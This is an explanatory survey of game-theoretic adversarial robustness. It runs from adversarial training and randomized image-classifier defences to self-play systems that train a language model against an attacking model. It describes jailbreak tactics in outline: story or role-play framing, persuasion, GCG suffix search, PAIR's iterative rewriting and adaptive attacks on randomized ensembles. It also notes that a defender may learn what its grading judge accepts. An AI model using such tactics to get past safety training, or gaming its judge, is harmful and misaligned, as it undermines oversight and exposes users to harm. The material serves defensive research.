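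In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the version of adversarial training that most later work builds on. The method attacks the training images, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats. It aims for the weights that give the lowest loss when the attacker alters every image to raise the loss as much as possible. This is the defender's side of a sequential game, since the attacker sees the weights before altering each image. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium if the network has a fixed shape and bounded weights. The equilibrium strategy for the defender, who moves first, is the network that adversarial training aims for. The proof doesn't show that training finds this network, and because the loss isn't convex in the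 weights, training may stop at a worse one.

In Pinot's test, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 42 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88 to 83 per cent. Some of that loss may be avoidable. Gao and colleagues trained a small network adversarially and then retrained it on ordinary images, letting the weights change by at most 3 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 72.2 to 75.4 per cent, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 40.1 per cent.

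### Three points and two classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The "images" are points on a line. Half are at position 0 and have the label −1. The other half are split evenly between positions −1 and 1 and have the label 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1.

The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier, $f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12$, outputs 1 for points to the left of −1/2 and −1 for points to the right. The right classifier, $f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12$, outputs 1 only for points to the right of 1/2. Without an attack, each classifier misclassifies one of the outer points, so its error is 1/4.

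An attacker can always move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. That alone makes the error 1/2. The attacker also has to decide where to send the points that start at 0, and the total error depends on this choice:

| | Points at 0 move to −1 | Points at 0 move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left classifier** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Right classifier** | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender commits to one classifier, the attacker sends the middle points to the side where that classifier answers 1, and every answer is wrong. If the attacker commits to a fixed attack, the defender picks the classifier that still gets the middle points right, and the error is 1/2. If both sides choose by coin toss, which is a mixed equilibrium, the classifier gets the middle points wrong half the time and the error is 3/4.

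In symbols, the side whose operator stands on the outside moves first:

$$\max_a\min_f \text{error}=\tfrac12\;<\;\tfrac34\;<\;\min_f\max_a \text{error}=1.$$

This has the same structure as the game with two entry points, where a player who moved first with a pure strategy was also worse off. Gao and colleagues prove that the ranking holds for neural networks trained on a finite set of images. The loss is highest when the network leads, lower when both sides choose simultaneously and may randomise, and lowest when the attacker leads, though some of the three values may be equal.

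The gaps in the example exist because the defender has only these two classifiers. Suppose it could also use one that answers −1 to everything. That classifier gets the outer points wrong and the middle points right wherever the attacker moves them, so its error is always 1/2. The defender can't do better, because an attacker who gathers all the points at 0 makes them impossible to tell apart. With the third classifier available, the error is 1/2 under every order of moves, and randomising doesn't lower it. So when a random mixture beats every fixed classifier a defender has tried, there may be a better fixed one it hasn't tried.

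### Why fixed choices are unstable

Pinot and colleagues found that the simultaneous game can have an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one classifier and one rule for altering images, only if the attacker faces no penalty for altering them. Even then, the equilibrium is degenerate.

In a simple example, two groups of points follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. One is labelled −1 and centred at −1, and the other is labelled 1 and centred at 1. The best boundary between them is at 0, with an error of 16 per cent. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.5 can shift each group 0.5 towards the other, which raises the error to 31 per cent. The best boundary for the shifted groups is still 0, so neither side would gain by changing its choice.

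In this equilibrium, the attacker moves points that are too far away to cross the boundary, and even points that the classifier already gets wrong. For a self-driving car, Pinot and colleagues note, this would mean altering every image that the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore gave the attacker a cost, and let it maximise

$$\text{error}-\lambda\,\Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ is either the share of points moved or the average distance moved, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

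When the attacker faces a penalty on the share of points it moves, it moves only points that the classifier gets right and that can reach the other side. In the example, these are the 15 per cent of points that lie within 0.5 of the boundary on their own side. Moving them across still raises the error to 31 per cent. But the strip between 0 and 0.5 now contains only points labelled −1, and the strip between −0.5 and 0 contains only points labelled 1. The defender's best response is to swap its answers in the two strips, which cuts the error to 7 per cent. The attacker then prefers to leave the nearby points where they are, because the new classifier already gets them wrong.

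Pinot and colleagues prove that with two labels and either kind of penalty, however small, this instability always arises and no pure equilibrium exists. They conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because once a classifier has adapted to one attack, a different attack becomes the best one. An attack prepared without seeing the classifier does strictly less damage than the best attack tailored to it.

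This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' proof that a best network exists, because the proof is about a leader, who needs only the network that does best once the attacker has replied. A Nash equilibrium also requires that network to be the best response to the attacker's reply, and in the strip example it isn't.

### Mixed equilibria

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by randomising, if the attacker faces a penalty and uses a fixed attack. For each input, the defender chooses at random between the original classifier and the best response to the attack on it, usually picking the original. The attack that beats the original fails against the best response. In their drawing of a few points near a boundary, the attacker can flip the classification of 8 points if the defender uses the ordinary classifier and 7 after adversarial training. Against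 an even mixture of the ordinary classifier and the best response, the attacker flips 6.5 on average.

Meunier and colleagues removed both restrictions on the attacker. Let $\mu$ be the defender's probabilities over classifiers and $Q$ a distribution of altered images that the attacker can reach within the limit. They prove that

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big]=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big].$$

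The loss has to be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, which the error rate of standard networks does. The symbol inf replaces min because the defender may be able to get as close as it likes to the lowest loss without reaching it. For any positive tolerance, there is therefore an approximate equilibrium in which the defender's worst-case loss is within that tolerance of the lowest possible value. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of possible weights is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous in the weights.

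The order of moves therefore makes no difference to the best achievable loss if the defender can randomise over networks and the attacker sees only the probabilities, not which network is drawn. The attacker has to randomise only if it moves first, because some fixed alteration of each image is always a best response to a known mixture.

The theorem doesn't show how much a defender gains by randomising, and the gain may be zero. Meunier and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier is optimal if the groups of images are far enough apart, but they leave open exactly when randomising is necessary. In their own test on CIFAR-10, mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1 percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took twelve times as long. They considered that the experiments required too much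 computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

Their method for networks is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, came closer to a guarantee with an algorithm that updates the networks and their probabilities together and adds random noise to each step of the attack. They prove that an idealised version, which moves continuously, converges to a mixed equilibrium, but a computer can only run the version that moves in steps.

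### A randomised defence and the attack that broke it

Pinot and colleagues used their theorem to build a defence with two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second in the ordinary way, but on images altered to fool the first. For each new image, the system used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, this randomised pair classified 55 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the figures were 40 and 26 per cent.

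Pinot and colleagues had adapted the attack to the defence, as good practice requires. Their attacker knew both networks and the probabilities, and maximised the average loss over the pair. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the average loss is the wrong quantity to maximise.

Suppose the attacker can move a point by a distance of 1. One classifier errs if the point moves 0.9 east, and the other errs if it moves 0.9 north. Either move would fool the pair half the time. But an attack on the average loss moves the point north-east, where that loss rises fastest, so the point goes only 0.71 east and 0.71 north. This fools neither classifier, so a tester would record perfect accuracy when the true figure is 50 per cent. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of this attack is the step an attacker would take against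 a single classifier that the defender may not be using.

Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it finds the smallest alteration that would fool it, adds this to the alteration so far, and keeps the result unless it makes the pair more accurate. If the classifiers are linear, have two labels and all classify the original point correctly, the attack always finds a successful alteration when one exists. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each defence classified correctly.

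| Image collection | One network, standard attack | Random pair, averaged attack | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The random pair seemed 11 to 15 points better than one network, but against the new attack it was 2 to 5 points worse. This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, since the single network faced only the standard attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of using the adversarially trained network and ran their attack at each setting. The best probability was always 1, so the defender should not randomise between these two networks.

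Giving the averaged attack on the CIFAR-10 pair ten fresh starts had raised the pair's measured accuracy from 61 to 63 per cent. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who tries harder shouldn't do worse. The extra starts did find a higher average loss, but that doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

The defence could fail even if Pinot's theorem is correct, because the theorem assumes exact best responses, first by the added classifier to the attack on the original and then by the attacker to the mixture. In practice, the added network learned from a limited set of altered images and was not trained against attacks aimed at itself, and the simulated attacker was much weaker than the best one. Dbouk and Shanbhag followed Pinot's procedure and used the averaged attack to choose each pair's mixing probability, so the defender's strategy was also based on an underestimate of the attacker.

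The same problem was worse for another mixture, made up of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87 per cent of images correctly under attacks aimed at the other two, and almost none under attacks aimed at itself. Choosing among them at random gave 43 per cent accuracy against the averaged attack and 15 per cent against the new one.

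### Attackers who can try again

These games also assume that the attacker gets one try per image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a randomised classifier gets the image right with probability $p$ each time, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.9$, the chance that it is right on all ten of ten tries is 35 per cent. A classifier that fixes its random numbers once and reuses them gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

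In the three-point example, randomising lowered the defender's error from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker can resend each altered point $N$ times, the share of points that get a wrong answer at least once is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{N+1}.$$

That is 75 per cent for one try and 98 per cent for five, so almost all the benefit of the coin toss is gone. A defender can preserve that benefit by penalising failed attempts, for instance by closing an account after a suspicious input. Lucas and colleagues consider systems where queries are cheap and carry no risk.

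If the random numbers are fixed, an attacker who knows them can prepare for them. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three published defences that add random noise to an image, against an attacker with full access. One defence classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. Its fixed and random versions were about equally accurate with five or more copies, and the original design uses 100. Another defence adds noise and then shifts the image slightly towards the kind of image it was trained on. It also did about as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

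The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. It classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with random noise but only 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the robustness remained, but a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with their general claim that fixing the noise does no harm. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83 per cent, and alternating between three restored it to 88. A defender could therefore rotate three patterns, which gives a persistent attacker three different chances per image instead of an unlimited number.

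The 88 per cent figure also calls for caution, because random noise makes a defence harder to test. An attack that follows the slope of the loss may fail because the noise keeps changing the slope, even if a successful alteration exists. Dbouk and Shanbhag's result shows how far such a figure can fall when someone finds a better attack.

### Training that never settles

Adversarial training resembles alternating best responses, in which the attacker responds to the current network, the defender responds to the attack, and so on. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game that has a pure equilibrium.

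Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least its average. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for images labelled 1 and −0.01 for images labelled −1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it down for the images labelled 1, to an average of −0.01. The classifier that best fits the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts it up, to an average of 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights keep flipping and never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

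In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.01, half of what it could. The feature then averages zero for both labels, so the classifier gives it no weight and the attacker has no reason to change the shift. As in the inspection game, an indifferent player has to behave in one particular way to keep the other side from changing its strategy. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which relies only on features that the attacker can't reverse.

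This pure equilibrium doesn't contradict Pinot's theorem, because here the attacker faces no penalty for alterations. If shifting a feature that the classifier ignores reduced the attacker's payoff at all, the attacker would stop shifting it, and the classifier would then do better by using the feature again.

A defender can avoid the cycle by moving as the leader. For a linear classifier, the worst alteration has a simple formula, so the defender can put it into the loss and minimise that directly. Balcan and colleagues compared this with alternating training on artificial data with 2,000 features. One feature was robust but matched the label only 70 per cent of the time. The others were weak and non-robust, but together they predicted the label almost perfectly. Alternating training produced a classifier that got all the ordinary examples right but none of the attacked ones. The leader's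 classifier got about 70 per cent of each right. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, after ten rounds, the leader's classifier got about 80 per cent of attacked images right and the alternating one about 20 per cent.

Ordinary adversarial training is less fragile than this suggests, because it doesn't compute a full best response in every round. The classifier of zeros and ones took five small steps per round. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one step, alternating training did about as well as the leader's method. Each extra step lowered alternating training's accuracy under attack by roughly 10 percentage points.

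A likely reason comes from the mathematics of the spam game, where the leader's calculation had an extra term for the sender's reply. In a zero-sum game, that term disappears for small changes, because the attacker is already making the worst alteration and gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly. A small step that lowers the loss on the current worst images therefore lowers the leader's loss too. A defender who takes small steps against a fresh attack each time is also the slower side, and Zrnic and colleagues found that the slower side acts as leader.

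### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Even when training settles, it doesn't directly minimise the number of errors, which is what the defender cares about. That number jumps as the weights change, so there is no slope to follow. Training instead uses a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. In adversarial training, the defender minimises this loss and the attacker maximises it.

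Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. A suitably scaled smooth loss is never below the error, so pushing it down also limits the error. Pushing it up guarantees nothing. Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can produce either of two altered images:

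| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Loss | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image A** | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | No |
| **Image B** | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises the loss chooses A, and the network still answers correctly. A tester would conclude that the network had withstood the attack, and a defender who trained on A would be preparing for the wrong image.

Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one:

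$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

A positive margin means an error, so the largest margin the attacker can reach is positive exactly when a successful attack exists. With ten labels, the attacker runs nine attacks, one towards each wrong label, and keeps the one with the largest margin. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy on the resulting images. The two sides' interests are still exactly opposed, and the game is general-sum only because the computer optimises the margin for the attacker and the cross-entropy for the defender. This argument differs from Brückner and Scheffer's, which was that real attackers want something other than the defender's errors.

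The margin is a suitable objective for the attacker but not for the defender. Gao and colleagues state that if both sides use it, the equilibrium network has the highest possible accuracy under attack, but their argument doesn't establish this. A network with margins of −1 and −1 on two attacked images classifies both correctly, while a network with margins of −5 and 1 gets one wrong. A defender who minimises the average margin would choose the less accurate network, because its average is −2 rather than −1.

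Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10. As an attack, it matched AutoAttack, a more complicated suite of attacks used as a standard test. As a training method, it avoided robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on new images while still rising on the training images. But its networks were only about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for separate objectives and also describes the robustness as competitive, not better. The correction therefore seems to have helped more with testing defences than with building them.

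## Training a language model against an attacking model

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a story. Nobody can list every jailbreak in advance, so researchers have begun to train a second language model to invent them while the first learns to resist. In these games, the first model is the defender and the second is the attacker.

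### Three training games

Three recent systems use the same basic round. The attacker receives a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to make the defender misjudge it. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. Another language model, the judge, evaluates the reply. Reinforcement learning then makes each player more likely to write the kind of text that earned a high reward. The seeds include harmless requests because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

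*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a training method whose core is a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The defender gains if its reply is harmless, and gains again if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. It loses the same amounts for the opposite outcomes, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. One model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both in the same update.

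*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame. It trains the attacker and defender as separate models, updates both at every step, and does not give them opposite payoffs. Its judge compares replies in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at giving accurate scores. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares these two replies to decide which prompt was the better attack.

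In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) describe their game as sequential. They also use two models but train them alternately, freezing one while the other learns. They first taught the attacker 20 rewriting strategies, such as role-play and persuasion, because ordinary models often refused to write attacks.

| System | Payoffs | Models | Updates | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Zero-sum, plus rewards for following the rules | One, in both roles | Both roles together | Nash |
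| AdvGame | General-sum | Two | Both at every step | Nash, with a penalty for straying from a reference model |
| MAGIC | Zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker | Two | In alternation | Subgame perfect |

Sharing one model saves computing power, but both of the other groups object to it. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposed rewards pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem and had to standardise the rewards separately for each role before one model could learn both.

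### How a zero-sum attacker profits from gibberish

AdvGame's judge prefers replies that comply with harmless seeds and deflect harmful ones by steering the user towards safe information on a related subject. Paulus and colleagues chose not to make the game zero-sum by giving the attacker the opposite preferences. They argue that doing so would make the attacker's task too easy, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. An attacker that found a way to make the defender produce gibberish would keep winning, and the defender would learn little about disguised requests.

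AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one. The table uses made-up payoffs to show the difference for a harmful seed.

| Defender's reply | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff if zero-sum | Attacker's payoff in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Complies | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes gibberish | −1 | 1 | −1 |

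In AdvGame, both players lose from gibberish, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker could still exploit the scoring by changing the subject. If the seed were a harmless question about cooking and the attacker replaced it with one about gardening, the defender would rightly answer about gardening, but the judge, which compares the reply with the seed, would count the answer as a deflection. A separate check therefore rejects prompts that don't keep the seed's meaning.

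The severity of the gibberish problem depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's judge only labels replies as harmful or harmless and as refusals or answers. Gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt presumably counts as a harmless answer, so the defender gets the full reward and the attacker gains nothing by provoking it. But this also means the defender has no incentive to write well. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's rewards alone could make the model worse at conversation, so they added ordinary training on good answers to prevent this.

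### What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

Let $r(x,y)$ be the defender's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful reply scores up to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

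This proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually draw their replies at random, and for them the same argument limits only the average score. If $V$ is the value of the game and $\sigma_D^*$ the defender's equilibrium strategy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The attacker would switch to any prompt with an average below $V$, and $V$ can't be negative because the defender could refuse everything.

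Replies can average above zero even if some are unsafe. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, where the defender can do no better than 0. On prompt B, the defender's replies score +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.2. The attacker wants a low score, so it gains nothing by switching to B. The defender gains nothing by improving its replies to B, because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, although a real user might well send B and 40 per cent of the replies to it are unsafe. The attacker would have a reason to switch only if that share rose above 50 per cent.

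The problem can't arise on prompts that the attacker does send. Every unsafe reply to those prompts lowers the defender's payoff, so a defender in equilibrium would refuse instead.

Liu and colleagues point out that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. They also extend it to a game with rules, in which the attacker must keep the seed's intent and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem carries over unchanged, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the rules forbid. The proof would work with a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely.

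### What subgame perfection adds

Wen and colleagues require the defender to give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that if refusing always scores at least 0, then

$$r(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and every }y\text{ with }\sigma_D^*(y\mid x)>0.$$

A defender could raise its average score by replacing any reply that scores below the best one available. So a defender that can't raise its average always gives a reply with the best available score, which is at least the score for refusing. In the example, it would have to give the +1 reply to prompt B every time.

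Wen and colleagues contrast their sequential game with Liu's, which they describe as simultaneous. But in both systems the defender reads the prompt before it replies. The guarantees differ because a Nash equilibrium requires good replies only to prompts the attacker actually sends. For the same reason, it allowed the spammer's empty threat of a flood.

The stronger theorem describes a perfect defender but doesn't show that an attacking model helps to produce one. Its proof doesn't use the attacker's payoffs or strategy, so a defender that learned the best reply to every prompt in some other way would be just as safe. Wen and colleagues accept that computing the equilibrium exactly is generally intractable, so they approximate it by training the two players in turn. While the attacker trains, it learns how the current defender replies to each prompt, but it doesn't anticipate how the defender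 will change after training on that prompt.

### General-sum payoffs and the reference model

Without zero-sum payoffs, a Nash equilibrium doesn't even guarantee the defender a good average on every prompt. The guarantee holds in a zero-sum game because the attacker gains by sending any prompt on which the defender does badly. In a general-sum game, the attacker may gain nothing from such a prompt. Suppose prompt B makes the defender write gibberish every time. Under AdvGame's payoffs, this hurts the defender but gives the attacker no reward, so the attacker never sends B and the defender has no reason to improve on it. The same applies to prompts that produce harmful replies of a kind the attacker isn't rewarded for.

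AdvGame closes this gap with a penalty that many training methods use to keep a model's text readable. Each player loses $\beta$ times a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the model before training. Paulus and colleagues show that the equilibrium strategies are then

$$\sigma_A^*(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\sigma_A^{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,e^{\bar u_A(s,x)/\beta},\qquad \sigma_D^*(y\mid s,x)\;\propto\;\sigma_D^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u_D(s,x,y)/\beta},$$

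where $s$ is the seed and $\bar u_A$ is the attacker's average reward over the defender's replies. These formulas have the form of quantal response, with $\lambda=1/\beta$ and the reference model's probabilities as weights.

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the attacker has a positive probability of sending any prompt that its reference model can produce. The only exceptions are prompts that lose the seed's meaning, to which AdvGame assigns an infinitely bad reward. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender must therefore reply optimally to each of the remaining prompts, just as it must in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

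An optimal reply in this game can be unsafe, because the penalty also keeps some probability on every reply the defender's reference model could give. Suppose the reference model gives safe and unsafe replies equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues use. If the judge prefers the safe reply 73 per cent of the time, the rewards differ by 1, and the equilibrium defender gives the unsafe reply about once in 22,000 times. If the judge prefers the safe reply only 52.5 per cent of the time, the defender gives the unsafe one 27 per cent of the time.

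The formula for the defender also assumes that it knows the seed. The real defender sees only the prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer from it whether the request is harmful. If the attacker can write the same prompt for a harmful seed and a harmless one, the best reply depends on how often the seed is harmful. Suppose the defender earns 1 for handling a request correctly and −1 for handling it wrongly, and the seed behind a given prompt is harmful 30 per cent of the time. The defender should then comply, even though it will be wrong in those 30 per cent of cases. This is a game of incomplete information, like the one with high-gain and low-gain users, and subgame perfection doesn't remove the error.

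Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also train with a penalty for straying from a reference model, although their theorems leave it out. In practice, the main difficulty for all three systems is that training runs are short. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, so the defender will almost certainly never see a prompt that the attacker's equilibrium strategy produces once in a billion attempts.

### Results on a small model

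All three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. Paulus's and Wen's groups each compared their own system with the version that Liu's group had trained and published. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Reported by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared jailbreaks | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
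| WildJailbreak | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| GCG | Paulus and colleagues | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | Wen and colleagues | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| WildJailbreak | Wen and colleagues | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| PAIR | Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| GCG | Wen and colleagues | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
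| X-Teaming, several turns | Wen and colleagues | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

HarmBench, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are fixed collections of prompts, so they test a defender on attacks that were not designed for it. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the defender. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each failed attempt, and GCG uses the defender's parameters to search for a string of characters that bypasses its safeguards.

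AdvGame's defender does well against every attack tested except GCG. Paulus and colleagues trained it only against readable text, and suggest using filters that detect improbable wording to catch strange strings. AdvGame does better than MAGIC on WildJailbreak and PAIR, the two tests that both papers ran with similar starting figures, though their settings weren't identical.

Qwen3Guard rewarded MAGIC's defender during training and also graded most of its tests, which may have made the results look better than they were. On plain HarmBench requests with no jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent when graded by Qwen3Guard. In a separate HarmBench test graded by GPT-4o, the rate for unrevised requests fell only from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the defender may partly have learned what Qwen3Guard accepts. Liu and colleagues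 checked for this by using other judges, and Self-RedTeam still reduced the success rate of PAIR on this model from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent.

Both new systems still complied with most harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, so they did not achieve their results by refusing everything. AdvGame lowered compliance on these prompts from 100 to 94.4 per cent, and MAGIC lowered it from 99.2 to 96.8. AdvGame did worse with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where compliance fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which didn't write enough convincing harmless prompts for the defender to learn from. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that users had shared online, the attack success rate for Llama fell only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent.

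### How much the game contributes

A defender might improve because the attacker keeps adapting to it, or because it practises on disguised prompts. Wen and colleagues compared several versions of their system on Qwen2.5-7B. In the version without a game, the defender trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker. Another version had a trained attacker that stayed frozen, and a third used an ordinary model, not trained to rewrite prompts, as the attacker. The first two columns of figures show percentages for WildJailbreak, and the third shows percentages for XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

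| Version | Attack success | Compliance, harmless disguised prompts | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| No game | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary model as attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full system let through more attacks than any of the reduced versions, but it complied with 96.8 per cent of the harmless disguised prompts, compared with 49.6 per cent for the version without a game. The version with a frozen attacker achieved 42 points of that 47-point gain. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the full system would be right 88.5 per cent of the time on WildJailbreak and the version with the frozen attacker 89.5 per cent.

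The attacker's learning seems to have made the defender more helpful on ordinary requests rather than more resistant to attack. The full system complied with more XSTest requests than the version with the frozen attacker, and its answers beat those of a reference model 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for that version.

In AdvGame's ablation, however, the benefit of an attacker that learns varied by test. Training against a frozen attacker instead raised the attack success rate from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 10.3 to 15.0 per cent on DAN, but only from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent on HarmBench, the test behind the headline result.

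The training method also accounts for part of AdvGame's success. Paulus and colleagues tried a version that learned from numerical scores instead of comparisons, which is closer to Self-RedTeam's method. It still had separate models and general-sum payoffs, but its attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.9 per cent, not far below Self-RedTeam's 16.8. On that test, most of AdvGame's advantage seems to come from how it learns from the judge, and little from its payoffs. On WildJailbreak the split is more even, with attack success rates of 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam, 22.3 for the version with scores and 8.5 for the one with comparisons.

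Other defences don't use an attacking language model. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame on Llama with circuit breakers, a method that retrains a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.4 per cent with AdvGame and 7.3 per cent with circuit breakers. On DAN, it was 42 per cent with AdvGame and only 1 per cent with circuit breakers. However, the model with circuit breakers complied with only 48 per cent of harmless disguised prompts, compared with 70 per cent for the AdvGame model. The two methods started from slightly different versions of Llama.

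Liu and colleagues report a clearer benefit from self-play. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2 per cent after self-play and 50.5 per cent after training the defender alone. On HarmBench the rates were 6.4 and 8.4 per cent, and on DAN they were about equal. But the defender trained alone apparently saw only plain requests, because it had no attacker to rewrite them. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of training on disguised prompts from the effect of training against an attacker that adapts.

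Their evidence about attackers is stronger. When they trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86 per cent of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. Game theory predicts this, because some single tactic is always a best response to a fixed opponent, while an opponent that adapts makes any single tactic less effective over time. A developer who wants a wide range of attacks for testing therefore has a good reason to let the defender learn too, even if the defender gains only a little.

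*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker and a varied collection of defenders against each other at the same time. It calls this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. It reports that on tests the defenders didn't train on, self-play makes them more robust than training against frozen attackers does.

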